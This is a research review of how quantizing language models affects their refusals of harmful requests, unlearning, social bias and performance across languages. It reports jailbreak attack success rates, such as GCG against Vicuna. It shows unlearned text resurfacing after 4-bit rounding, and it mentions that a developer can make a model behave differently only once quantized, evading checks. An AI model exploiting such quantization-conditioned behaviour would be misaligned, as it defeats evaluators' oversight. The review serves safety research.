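The results for AWQ, the supposed QAT method, were mixed, and they aren't evidence about QAT. Belkhiter and colleagues sent 56 harmful questions to Vicuna 13B, an older open chat model. When the questions were asked without any attempt to trick the model, human raters found an ASR of 33.9% for the original, 44.6% for AWQ and 39.3% for GPTQ. The gap between AWQ and the original is only six questions. Against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, AWQ lowered the ASR from 92.9% to 66.1%.

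### Repairing refusals with Q-resafe

Chen and colleagues also developed a repair method, Q-resafe, which trains an already quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own. It works in four steps:

1. Send each prompt to both the original and the quantized model. Label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected. This requires no human labelling.
2. Score how much each weight w matters, using |w × ∂L/∂w|, where L is the loss on sample answers. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.
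3. Train an adapter that changes only the highest-scoring weights, by default the top 60%. Choose the weights again every 1,000 steps, because the scores shift during training.
4. Round the adapter's changes and add them to the quantized weights, so the repaired model stays in the low-bit format.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of teaching a model to prefer one answer over another. Its loss for each pair is

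−log σ( β log [Q(preferred) / Q₀(preferred)] − β log [Q(rejected) / Q₀(rejected)] )

Here Q is the probability that the model being repaired assigns to an answer, and Q₀ is the quantized model's probability before the repair. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. At the start, Q equals Q₀ and the loss is 0.69. If the model becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β set to 1. The team used a β of 0.01.

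With harmless data at 4 bits, Q-resafe brought the ASR down to 1.8% for Llama and 10.1% for Gemma, close to the originals' 0.3% and 9.2%. With 100 harmful examples, the figures were 14.1% and 11.0%, far better than the 93.8% and 75.9% for LLM-QAT. The team also varied the share of Llama's weights that the method could change:

| Share of weights changed | ASR | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
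| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 42.2% | none |

Selecting which weights to change saves time rather than improving safety, since changing every weight worked at least as well as changing a selection. Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that identifying the safety-critical weights is crucial, but at 0% the method changes nothing. Q-resafe was also faster than ordinary DPO but about equally effective. It lowered the LLM-QAT model's ASR to 1.6% in 1.2 GPU-hours, while DPO reached 1.5% in 9.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the repair data left the ASR at 12.4%, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on preferences.

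It's unclear how closely the repaired model resembles the original. After repair with harmless data, Llama scored 7.14 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the original, so the repair seems to have changed more than refusals. The team also didn't test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, and a model that refused too much would still have a low attack success rate (ASR).

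For AWQ, the team used a training-free version of Q-resafe, which keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Under top-p 0.7 sampling, Llama's attack success rate was 25.0%, compared with 25.1% for the original model. But if the team kept the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, the model averaged 11.2 bits per weight, making it nearly three times the size of a model with every weight at 4 bits.

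### Fewer needless refusals in gpt-oss

QAT can also preserve training that makes a model refuse less. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-20b with most of its weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. In NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training*, engineers tried to reduce its refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about ways to make fire. They converted the model to 16 bits, fine-tuned it on Amazon's FalseReject dataset, then continued at a lower learning rate under simulated rounding. LMSYS gives the share of harmless test requests that each version handled correctly:

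| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, then QAT in MXFP4 | 97% |

NVIDIA found that plain rounding lost 39 of the 68 points gained through fine-tuning, while QAT kept nearly all of them. It also found that going straight to QAT without the 16-bit fine-tuning gave worse results.

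This is good evidence that QAT can preserve a trained change in refusals, but not that it makes a model safer. The published results cover only harmless requests, so a model that complied with everything would also pass. NVIDIA nevertheless lists safety among the method's benefits. Testing the same four versions on harmful requests would show whether the model had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only to refuse less.

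### An experiment with five versions

A fair test would make five versions of one model and give the trained versions the same data.

| Version | Precision | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16-bit | none |
| PTQ | 4-bit | none |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16-bit | task loss |
| QAT | 4-bit, simulated during training | task loss |
| QAD | 4-bit, simulated during training | match the original's probabilities |

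The difference between PTQ and the original shows the effect of rounding alone, and the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and the original shows the effect of training alone. If the two effects simply added up, the ASR after QAT would be

expected ASR = ASR after PTQ + ASR after fine-tuning − original ASR

If the actual figure is lower than expected, QAT has repaired some of the damage. The Llama figures above illustrate this, although they come from different tests and can't support a conclusion. The expected ASR would be 17.4 + 16.1 − 0.3 = 33.2%. LLM-QAT's actual ASR of 16.9% would mean that QAT had repaired nearly all of the rounding damage but left the damage from fine-tuning. If QAD then had a much lower ASR than QAT on the same data, the task loss would probably be the cause of the remaining harm.

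Mathematics results from *ReQAT* (2026) show why the comparison needs a fine-tuned 16-bit version. A reasoning model with 14 billion weights originally scored 56.8% on AIME competition problems. It scored 62.3% after QAT in MXFP4 and 65.5% after ordinary fine-tuning at 16 bits. The improvement therefore came from the training rather than quantization, and the QAT version scored about 3 points below the fine-tuned 16-bit version.

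The three 4-bit versions should use the same number format and block size, and all five should run with the same software, prompts and sampling settings. The trained versions should also get the same number of training steps, and each should be trained with several random seeds. Because harmful replies can increase early in training and decrease later, researchers should test each trained version after every pass over the data.

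It would help to run the experiment on two harmless datasets, one from an outside source and one written by the original model. QAT and QAD would have the same targets, on average, on the data written by the original model. If QAT weakened refusals only with the outside data, the likely cause would be the mismatch between that data and the original model.

The test needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and incoherent replies should be counted separately. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe. The results also depend on the judge. Agnihotri and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of harmful requests according to one judge and 35.9% according to another, although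 the prompts differed somewhat. The same judge should therefore assess all five versions, and people should check a sample of the replies.

Researchers would also need about 900 harmful requests per version, compared with the 520 in AdvBench, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 15% and 20%. This estimate treats the versions' results as independent.

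No one seems to have published this experiment, but part of it would be easy to run. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that Google trained its QAT models for about 5,000 steps to match the original models' probabilities, so they are examples of QAD as defined here. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, from June 2026, adds newer models in the same Q4_0 format. Without any training, researchers could round the 16-bit originals to Q4_0 and compare the refusals of the original, rounded and Google-quantized versions. That would test whether QAD preserves refusals better than plain rounding, but testing QAT with the task loss would still require new training runs.

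## Can rounding undo what fine-tuning taught?

Rounding can undo part of what fine-tuning taught, and in some experiments it has undone nearly all of it. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can give the weight the same value it would have had without fine-tuning. The clearest cases come from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose certain knowledge, such as private data or the text of a copyrighted book. Some unlearned models pass tests of forgetting at 16 bits but reproduce the text when rounded to 4 bits. Other experiments found little or no recovery of the lost knowledge, so the effect depends on how the developer trained and rounded the model.

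### Small changes on a coarse grid

Suppose the grid points lie 0.13 apart and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.52, which is a grid point, to 0.55. The next grid point is 0.65, and the midpoint between the two is 0.585, so the new weight rounds back to 0.52. If what the model learned in fine-tuning consists of many such small changes, rounding can erase it.

Most weights don't start exactly on a grid point, however. A weight of 0.57 that moves by the same 0.03 crosses a boundary, so its rounded value jumps from 0.52 to 0.65. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, 23% of them (0.03 / 0.13) will cross one. Each of those changes by 0.13, so the average change across all weights is still 0.03. Rounding therefore turns many small changes into fewer large ones. This can still damage what fine-tuning taught, because which weights change depends on how close they were to a boundary, not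 on how much they matter.

The scale can shift too. If fine-tuning raises the largest weight in the block from 0.91 to 0.98, the step grows from 0.13 to 0.14, and the weight of 0.55 rounds to 0.56. Even a weight that fine-tuning left at 0.52 would round to 0.56.

### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. Its models, each with 7 billion weights, had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The team then tried to make the models forget some of the articles, or the books, in two main ways. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but eases off once the probability is well below the original model's.

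Models trained with gradient ascent alone scored zero even on knowledge they were meant to keep. The team therefore also combined each method with a term that protects other knowledge, either by training on texts to keep or by holding the model's probabilities on those texts close to the original model's (a KL term). The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the unwanted text matched the actual text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

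| Version | News, 16-bit | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, 16-bit | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the unwanted text | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + texts to keep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
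| NPO + texts to keep | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL term | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

On average, these four methods left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% appears to be measured against the original model at 4 bits, which had also lost some of the text. For example, Zhang and colleagues report about 89% (75.6 / 85.3) for gradient ascent with the KL term on Books. Measured against the 16-bit original, that figure would be 76%.

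Rounding also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a set of texts to keep, the model's score on questions about the kept news articles rose from 34.2 at 16 bits to 47.7 at 4 bits, close to the original model's 48.2 after rounding. Rounding normally lowers such scores, so this is good evidence that the model had moved back towards its state before unlearning. On the News data, GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding.

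### Mixed replications

Later studies on the same benchmark disagree. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) reproduced one result almost exactly, while *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) found strong recovery with some methods and none with others. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as further evidence of the failure, but its scores for reproducing unwanted text mostly fell after rounding. RMU, in the table below, scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted text.

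| Method and text | Study | Before rounding | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + texts to keep, News | Zhang and colleagues | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| | Mishra and Mehreen | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| | Abitante and colleagues | 52.2 | 42.1 |
| NPO + KL term, Books | Zhang and colleagues | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| | Abitante and colleagues | 51.4 | 38.7 |
| RMU, Books | Zhang and colleagues | 14.2 | 50.5 |
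| | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 11.1 | 8.4 |

In the News row from Abitante and colleagues, the model had forgotten so little at 16 bits that rounding to 4 bits could recover little. That doesn't explain their Books results. NPO with the KL term roughly halved the original model's score of 99.7, but at 4 bits the score fell further instead of rising towards the rounded original's 94.8. When gradient ascent was combined with texts to keep, it removed the Books text completely, and the score stayed at zero at 4 bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw it rise to 17.9.

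### Testing the explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small weight changes. Unlearning typically uses low learning rates and penalties that protect other knowledge, so the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same 4-bit model. Mishra and Mehreen measured this for gradient ascent combined with texts the model should retain. Weights had moved by 0.00003 on average, and at 4 bits at least 99.9% of them rounded to the same value as in the original model. However, they used a single rounding grid for a whole matrix or the whole model, with a step of up to 0.268. Common 4-bit formats give each small block of weights its own scale, so their steps are finer and more weights would round to a different value.

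The share of unchanged weights also can't be the whole explanation, because about 99% were unchanged at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting survived. How reliably the remaining changes reflect the fine-tuning may matter more. Suppose 1,000 weights each move by 0.00003 in a useful direction and the 4-bit step is 0.01. About three weights will cross a rounding boundary, but by chance it could easily be one or five. With 8-bit steps, which are 16 times finer, about 48 will cross, typically give or take seven. Nearly all the weights revert in both cases, but the changes that survive at 8 bits are a much more reliable sample of what fine-tuning changed.

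Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, point out that MUSE first fine-tunes models on the text they will later unlearn. The memory of the Harry Potter books therefore also came from fine-tuning, at the same learning rate and for the same number of passes as Zhang and colleagues used to remove it. Yet it largely survived 4-bit rounding, with a score of 85.3 compared with 13.6 for a model never trained on the books. So rounding doesn't erase fine-tuning in general. Unlearning is probably more fragile because its two goals conflict, which keeps the changes small.

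### A lesson lost at 8 bits

Rounding can also weaken the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, even at 8 bits. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of dialogues to give it a distinctive style. They then rounded the model to an 8-bit floating-point format and scored its style and general ability from 0 to 2.

| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
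| Before fine-tuning | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| 8-bit, standard scales | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| 8-bit, scales chosen for least rounding error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| 8-bit, scales chosen to keep the direction of changes | 1.718 | 1.380 |

Standard rounding removed 42% of the style gain from fine-tuning, and choosing scales to minimize rounding error removed 97%. Yu and colleagues recovered the style by choosing scales so that, after rounding, as many weights as possible still differed from their original values in the direction fine-tuning had moved them. The two rows for searched scales show the most extreme results from three search ranges, but every range gave the same ordering.

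The starting weights probably made this model unusually vulnerable. DeepSeek released V3 in an 8-bit format, and the team converted it to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so every weight began exactly on an 8-bit grid point, like the 0.52 in the first example. If the new grid lines up with the old one, small changes all round back to the starting values, so they don't survive even on average. A search for the least rounding error may also tend to find the old grid. The same risk would apply to any model released in low precision, fine-tuned at 16 bits and then rounded again.

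### Unlearning built to survive rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. They call this SURE. These are the 4-bit results on Books:

| Method | Unwanted text, without SURE | With SURE | Knowledge to keep, without SURE | With SURE |
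|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + texts to keep | 17.9 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 75.6 | 16.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO + texts to keep | 66.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO + KL term | 70.9 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE stopped the models from reciting the books but lowered their scores on other knowledge by 6 to 16 points. It was less effective at removing facts. With NPO and the KL term, the 4-bit model still answered questions about the books as well as the rounded original did (36.9 compared with 36.8). With gradient ascent and texts to keep, the model's score on a truthfulness test also fell from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision. Zhang and colleagues warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

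Abitante and colleagues trained the unlearning into a small add-on (LoRA) at a high learning rate, then merged it into the model before rounding. With gradient ascent and the KL term, the 4-bit model scored almost zero on both reciting the books and answering questions about them. It also kept nearly as much other knowledge as the rounded original (50.3 compared with 51.1). On News, the same method barely removed the unwanted text even at 16 bits.

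Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a method that lowers the lead of each unwanted token over its closest rivals and stops once enough leads are small. At 4 bits it scored 0.9 for reciting Books and 5.8 for News, both below the scores of models never trained on the unwanted text. The method also uses LoRA with a high learning rate, so the size of the weight changes may explain the result as much as the new loss does. The published 4-bit scores measure only forgetting, not how much other knowledge survived rounding.

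Mishra and Mehreen's remedy, QUAIL, did not work in their main test. It pushes the model's output scores on unwanted text at least 0.5 away from the original model's. But the outputs can differ at 16 bits without any weight crossing a rounding boundary. On News, the 4-bit versions with QUAIL scored between 24.2 and 37.0 for reciting unwanted text, compared with 24.4 without it.

Developers can also avoid the problem by applying unlearning to a network that is already quantized, as in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model runs, so rounding has no weight changes to erase. The knowledge remains in the weights, though, and someone with a copy of the model could recover it by switching off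 the redirection.

Some researchers now include rounding in their tests of unlearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) divides a model's forgetting score after quantization by its score before and caps the result at 1, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.5. A model that scored 0.1 both times would get a 1 despite having forgotten almost nothing, so the ratio means little without the score before quantization. A developer can also deliberately make a model behave differently once quantized, so checks on the unquantized model don't cover the quantized version.

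### Does this explain lost refusals?

Developers usually teach refusals late in training, so rounding might return a chat model part of the way to the pre-trained model it came from. General damage can also lower a safety score without any such return. In tests by Wee and colleagues, three methods of rounding weights and activations to 4 bits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 62.6 to between 51.6 and 54.9. Those scores are closer to the pre-trained model's 50.3, which seems to fit a partial return. Plain rounding lowered the score to 37.5, well below the pre-trained model's, and roughly halved the average on 11 ordinary tests.

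Differences between rounding methods also count against the explanation. Plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ all restored unlearned text to about the same extent, whereas the loss of refusals varied widely among methods with the same number of bits. But rounding weakened Llama-3-8B's refusals more than random noise did, even though the noise damaged its perplexity far more, which suggests that general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals either.

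The method used by Yu and colleagues could directly test whether rounding erases what chat training taught. Researchers could make two rounded versions of a chat model with the same total rounding error, one of which better preserves the direction of the changes made by chat training. If that version refused many more harmful requests, the other version's lower refusal rate would probably be due to erased changes. They could also check whether rounding moves the model's replies to harmful requests towards the pre-trained model's, and whether random noise of the same size moves them as far.

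### What training under simulated rounding changes

What a model learns during QAT should survive rounding, because a change to the full-precision copy of a weight doesn't affect the loss until the value crosses a rounding boundary. Training therefore can't reduce the loss through changes that rounding would erase.

NVIDIA's experiment with gpt-oss-20b supports this. QAT kept nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning, while plain rounding removed more than half of it. OpenAI had released the model at 4 bits, so its weights probably started on or near grid points, where rounding most easily erases small changes.

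For unlearning, the evidence is less encouraging. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, trained Llama-3-8B to forget facts about invented authors by minimising

L = −F(θ) − α F(Q(θ)) + λ R(θ)

Here F is the loss on facts to forget, R is the loss on facts to keep, θ is the weights and Q(θ) is the rounded weights. The coefficient α sets how strongly the model must also forget after rounding, and λ sets how strongly it must keep the other facts. When α is 0, this is ordinary gradient ascent with an added term for the facts to keep.

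| α | Accuracy on facts to forget, 16-bit | At 4 bits | Accuracy on facts to keep, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 6.0% | 31.7% |
| 1.5 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The forgetting survived rounding, but only because the model had forgotten nearly everything. This collapse may have more to do with gradient ascent, which also destroyed models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, than with simulated rounding. The training loss also protects other knowledge only in the unrounded model. Khan and Sohel conclude that no method they tested combines forgetting, usefulness and resistance to rounding, but their results seem to contradict this. SalUn, which updates only the most relevant weights, met their 5% limit on remembered facts at every precision in one of three runs, and its average accuracy on facts to keep was 58.1%.

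Their rounding test is also unusual because it simulates rounding in the add-on that holds the unlearning. They report no recovery when they merged the add-on into the model and rounded the merged model to a common 4-bit format. Their 8-bit results look unreliable, because every method scored exactly zero on the facts to be forgotten, including one that retained 63.6% of them at 16 bits.

The order of training probably matters too. If a developer makes a model unlearn a text at 16 bits and then runs QAT on unrelated data, rounding could bring the text back at the first step, and the ordinary task loss would not train the model to forget it again. Keeping the unlearning loss active during QAT should help. Distillation from the unlearned model might also work if the training data included the unwanted text. Either method would protect only the number format used in training, so converting the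 model to another format could still bring the text back.

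## Do the changes fall evenly across social groups and languages?

Suppose a language model gives biased answers to 30% of the questions about each of two groups. After quantization, the figure rises to 40% for one group and falls to 20% for the other. The average is still 30%, so a developer who checks only the average would conclude that the model's bias hadn't changed.

In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) tested a classifier that diagnoses skin conditions from images. Plain rounding to 4 bits left its overall accuracy almost unchanged (81.4% compared with 81.3%), but the accuracy gap between groups defined by patients' recorded sex grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. Language models rounded after training show similar shifts between social groups, and their performance often drops more in other languages than in English.

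### Social bias in 50 quantized models

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) is the largest study of this kind. Hua, Lotfi and Chen took ten chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and made five quantized versions of each. One version used plain rounding at 8 bits, and the other four were at 4 bits, using plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant (which evens out unusually large activations before rounding) respectively. They compared 5.1 million answers on 13 tests of bias.

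One of the tests, BBQ, describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is

score = (1 − share of "can't tell" answers) × (2 × S / (S + A) − 1)

where S counts answers that name the person a stereotype would suggest, and A counts answers that name the other person. If a model never answers "can't tell" and picks the stereotyped person 60 times out of 100, its score is 0.2. If rounding then changes ten answers in each direction, a fifth of the answers are different but the score is still 0.2.

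Hua and colleagues found that 13 to 14% of answers on BBQ and on a word-association test switched between biased and unbiased, even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly. The highest figure, 21%, came from a test of longer conversations, but it is less reliable because the classifier Llama Guard judged the replies. A graduate student checked the classifier's judgments on three other free-text tests and confirmed only 64% of the changes it had reported.

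The overall bias scores changed significantly in 11.4% of cases, about equally often for better and for worse. About 2% of scores changed with 8-bit rounding, compared with 9 to 13% with the 4-bit methods, hence the paper's claim that 4-bit models change four to six times as much. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with 6% of the most confident. This fits the earlier finding that answers with small margins flip first. To test whether uncertainty causes the changes, the team trained a small Qwen model to be either more or less certain before rounding it. More uncertainty led to more changes, although the training may also have altered other things.

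On BBQ, the models assigned almost no probability to the correct answer, "can't tell". Many of the changes are therefore probably swaps between two unjustified guesses, one that matches a stereotype and one that goes against it.

### The most affected groups

The paper's most striking figures are that bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Both are net changes on BBQ:

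change = share of answers that became biased − share that became unbiased

On questions about men, about 29% of the answers from a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B became biased and about 10% became unbiased, a net shift toward bias in 18.6% of answers. On questions about short people, a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 14B showed a net improvement of 14.1%, but that test had only 64 questions, so the improvement amounts to nine answers.

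These changes come from two different models, although Hua and colleagues describe them as changes within the same one. In the smaller model, bias also worsened by 17.0 points for women, so the model became more biased on gender questions generally. The larger model gives better evidence of uneven effects. On average across its five quantized versions, bias worsened by 11.0 points for Nigerians and 7 points for men, and improved by 10.3 points for short people.

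Across all the models, however, the average change was only +1.6 points for men and −1.1 for short people. The team picked out the most extreme results from many groups and models, so the largest figures are a poor guide to the typical change. Developers also can't use them to predict which groups another model will treat worse.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similarly mixed results. One test measured how much more often a model predicted a favourable outcome for one group than for another. This gap widened in 17 of 24 quantized versions, mostly by a small amount. In a Llama model, the gap fell from 6.1 to 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ but rose to 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ, so using more bits doesn't guarantee fairer results.

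### Losses in other languages

Concern about uneven losses began with image models, when Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 and 2020 that compression disproportionately harms a model's handling of rare features. Languages with little training data could be vulnerable for the same reason. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, using Cohere models with up to 103 billion weights. When they rounded the largest model's weights to 4 bits with one scale per column, automatic scores fell by 1.9% in languages such as Japanese and Arabic, compared with 0.7% in European languages written in the Latin alphabet.

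Human raters noticed much larger losses. With a finer 4-bit method, automatic scores fell by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, but when native speakers compared answers to 150 difficult prompts, their comparisons showed drops of 16.0% and 16.6%. These percentages aren't on the same scale as the automatic scores; they seem to come from win rates, so a 16% drop would mean that the quantized model won 42% of comparisons instead of 50%. The raters also found almost the same average drop in both groups of languages, and on an easier set of prompts they slightly preferred the quantized model's Japanese. The study is therefore better evidence that automatic scores miss damage than that the damage depends on the writing system.

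Since then, researchers have found much larger differences between languages in small models at very low precision. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) rounded Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using only English calibration data. Perplexity rose by a factor of 4.37 in Arabic and 1.35 in English. The table compares three languages, with accuracy measured on a translated version of the MMLU exam.

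| Language | Increase in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 times | 64.7% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 3.04 times | 52.1% | 30.7% |
| Korean | 3.49 times | 50.0% | 28.1% |

Accuracy fell by 21 to 23 points in all three languages. The model could still answer some questions in English afterwards, but its accuracy in Korean was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

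Larger models at higher precision seem less affected. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate loss in other languages for Llama 3.3 70B, even when English text guided the rounding. But languages with little training data may still be at risk in small models. According to *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), Qwen 3.5 4B lost 8.0% on commonsense questions in Yoruba but a negligible amount on those in Japanese.

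The choice of calibration data explains some of the unevenness. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, rounded two models to 4 bits using calibration data in different languages. Mixed-language data lowered average perplexity across ten languages by up to 3.52 points compared with English data. The choice of language affected GPTQ more than AWQ, as we would expect, because GPTQ fits its corrections to the calibration samples. The benefit was smaller on actual tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ, accuracy on the translated exam was 48.9% with English calibration data, 50.5% with mixed data and 44.3% with Swahili data alone. The difference between English and mixed data is close to the margin of error.

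### Safety and stereotypes across languages

Al Hakim and colleagues tested whether rounding affects safety and fairness differently across languages. They sent 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to each of three models, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite classified each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or unreadable). The table shows the change in percentage points after 4-bit rounding with GPTQ.

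| Model | Language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | English | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| | Korean | −7.0 | +5.7 | +1.5 |
| | Arabic | −1.4 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Llama | English | −4.6 | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| | Korean | −8.4 | −5.8 | +14.1 |
| | Arabic | −16.5 | −6.1 | +22.8 |
| Qwen | English | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| | Korean | −6.8 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| | Arabic | −9.1 | +3.1 | +6.0 |

Llama had the largest drops in safe replies, but its unsafe replies in Korean and Arabic also became less common. Its share of invalid replies grew instead, and in Korean that share was already 58% before quantization. Llama therefore mainly became worse at writing sensible replies in these languages. The results for Qwen, and for Gemma in Korean, are better evidence of weaker safety because unsafe replies increased.

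The fairness test was a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. Apart from one broken version of Gemma, no model's bias score on questions without a clear answer changed by more than about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy changed far more. On questions with a clear answer, AWQ lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.9 points in Turkish but only 2.2 in English. So a model's bias score can stay level while the model becomes much less useful to speakers of one language. English wasn't always the most stable language, though, and its scores changed more than the French ones on a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones.

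Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which set the scales for activations from each input as the model runs, are more stable than static ones, which fix every scale in advance. But both dynamic methods used 8 bits, while two of the three static methods, GPTQ and AWQ, used 4. The third, SmoothQuant, used 8 bits and was about as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen, so the number of bits may explain most of the difference. On Gemma, however, SmoothQuant made almost all replies invalid. When this quantized Gemma was given another set of harmful requests, an automatic classifier labelled all of its replies harmful.

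### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

To prevent these losses, the same team used its method of leaving the weights most critical to safety and fairness unrounded. The fairness part of the score for a weight w is

score = average of (∂F/∂w)² − β × average of (∂L/∂w)²

L is the ordinary loss on Wikipedia text, and F is the absolute difference between the model's losses on a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. A high score means a small change in the weight would affect the model's preference for stereotypes more than its general ability. The team protected the top 60% of weights and rounded the rest with AWQ. The table shows the share of safe replies to the harmful requests.

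| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The gains for Llama are suspiciously large. Protected weights keep their original values, so protecting them should bring the model closer to the original. Yet the protected version gave more than four times as many safe replies in Korean as the original did, even though the data used to choose the weights was in English. A difference in software or prompts could have produced the jump by reducing invalid replies. Running all three versions in the same set-up would test this.

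Protection also gives up much of the memory saving. With 60% of weights protected, the model is still 70% of its original size. Protecting only 20% reduces this to 40%. At 20%, Llama complied with 4.8% of a set of harmful English requests, compared with 6.0% under ordinary AWQ, but its score on the safety exam SafetyBench fell from 75.9% to 73.8%. The team didn't report results in other languages for this version.

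### What QAT might do

All of these language-model results concern PTQ. There seem to be no published measurements of how quantization-aware training (QAT) changes a language model's treatment of particular groups or languages.

In principle, the effect should depend on the training data, because the task loss is an average over all the texts:

average loss = Σ (share of texts in language g) × (loss in language g)

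If 95% of the training text is English and 5% is Korean, lowering the English loss by 0.02 reduces the average loss as much as lowering the Korean loss by 0.38. QAT could therefore repair the damage to English while leaving Korean damaged or making it worse. The same applies to social groups, and the model could also pick up stereotypes from the dataset. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) should keep the model's treatment of each group closer to the original's, including its existing biases, but a language that is rare in the training text would still have little influence.

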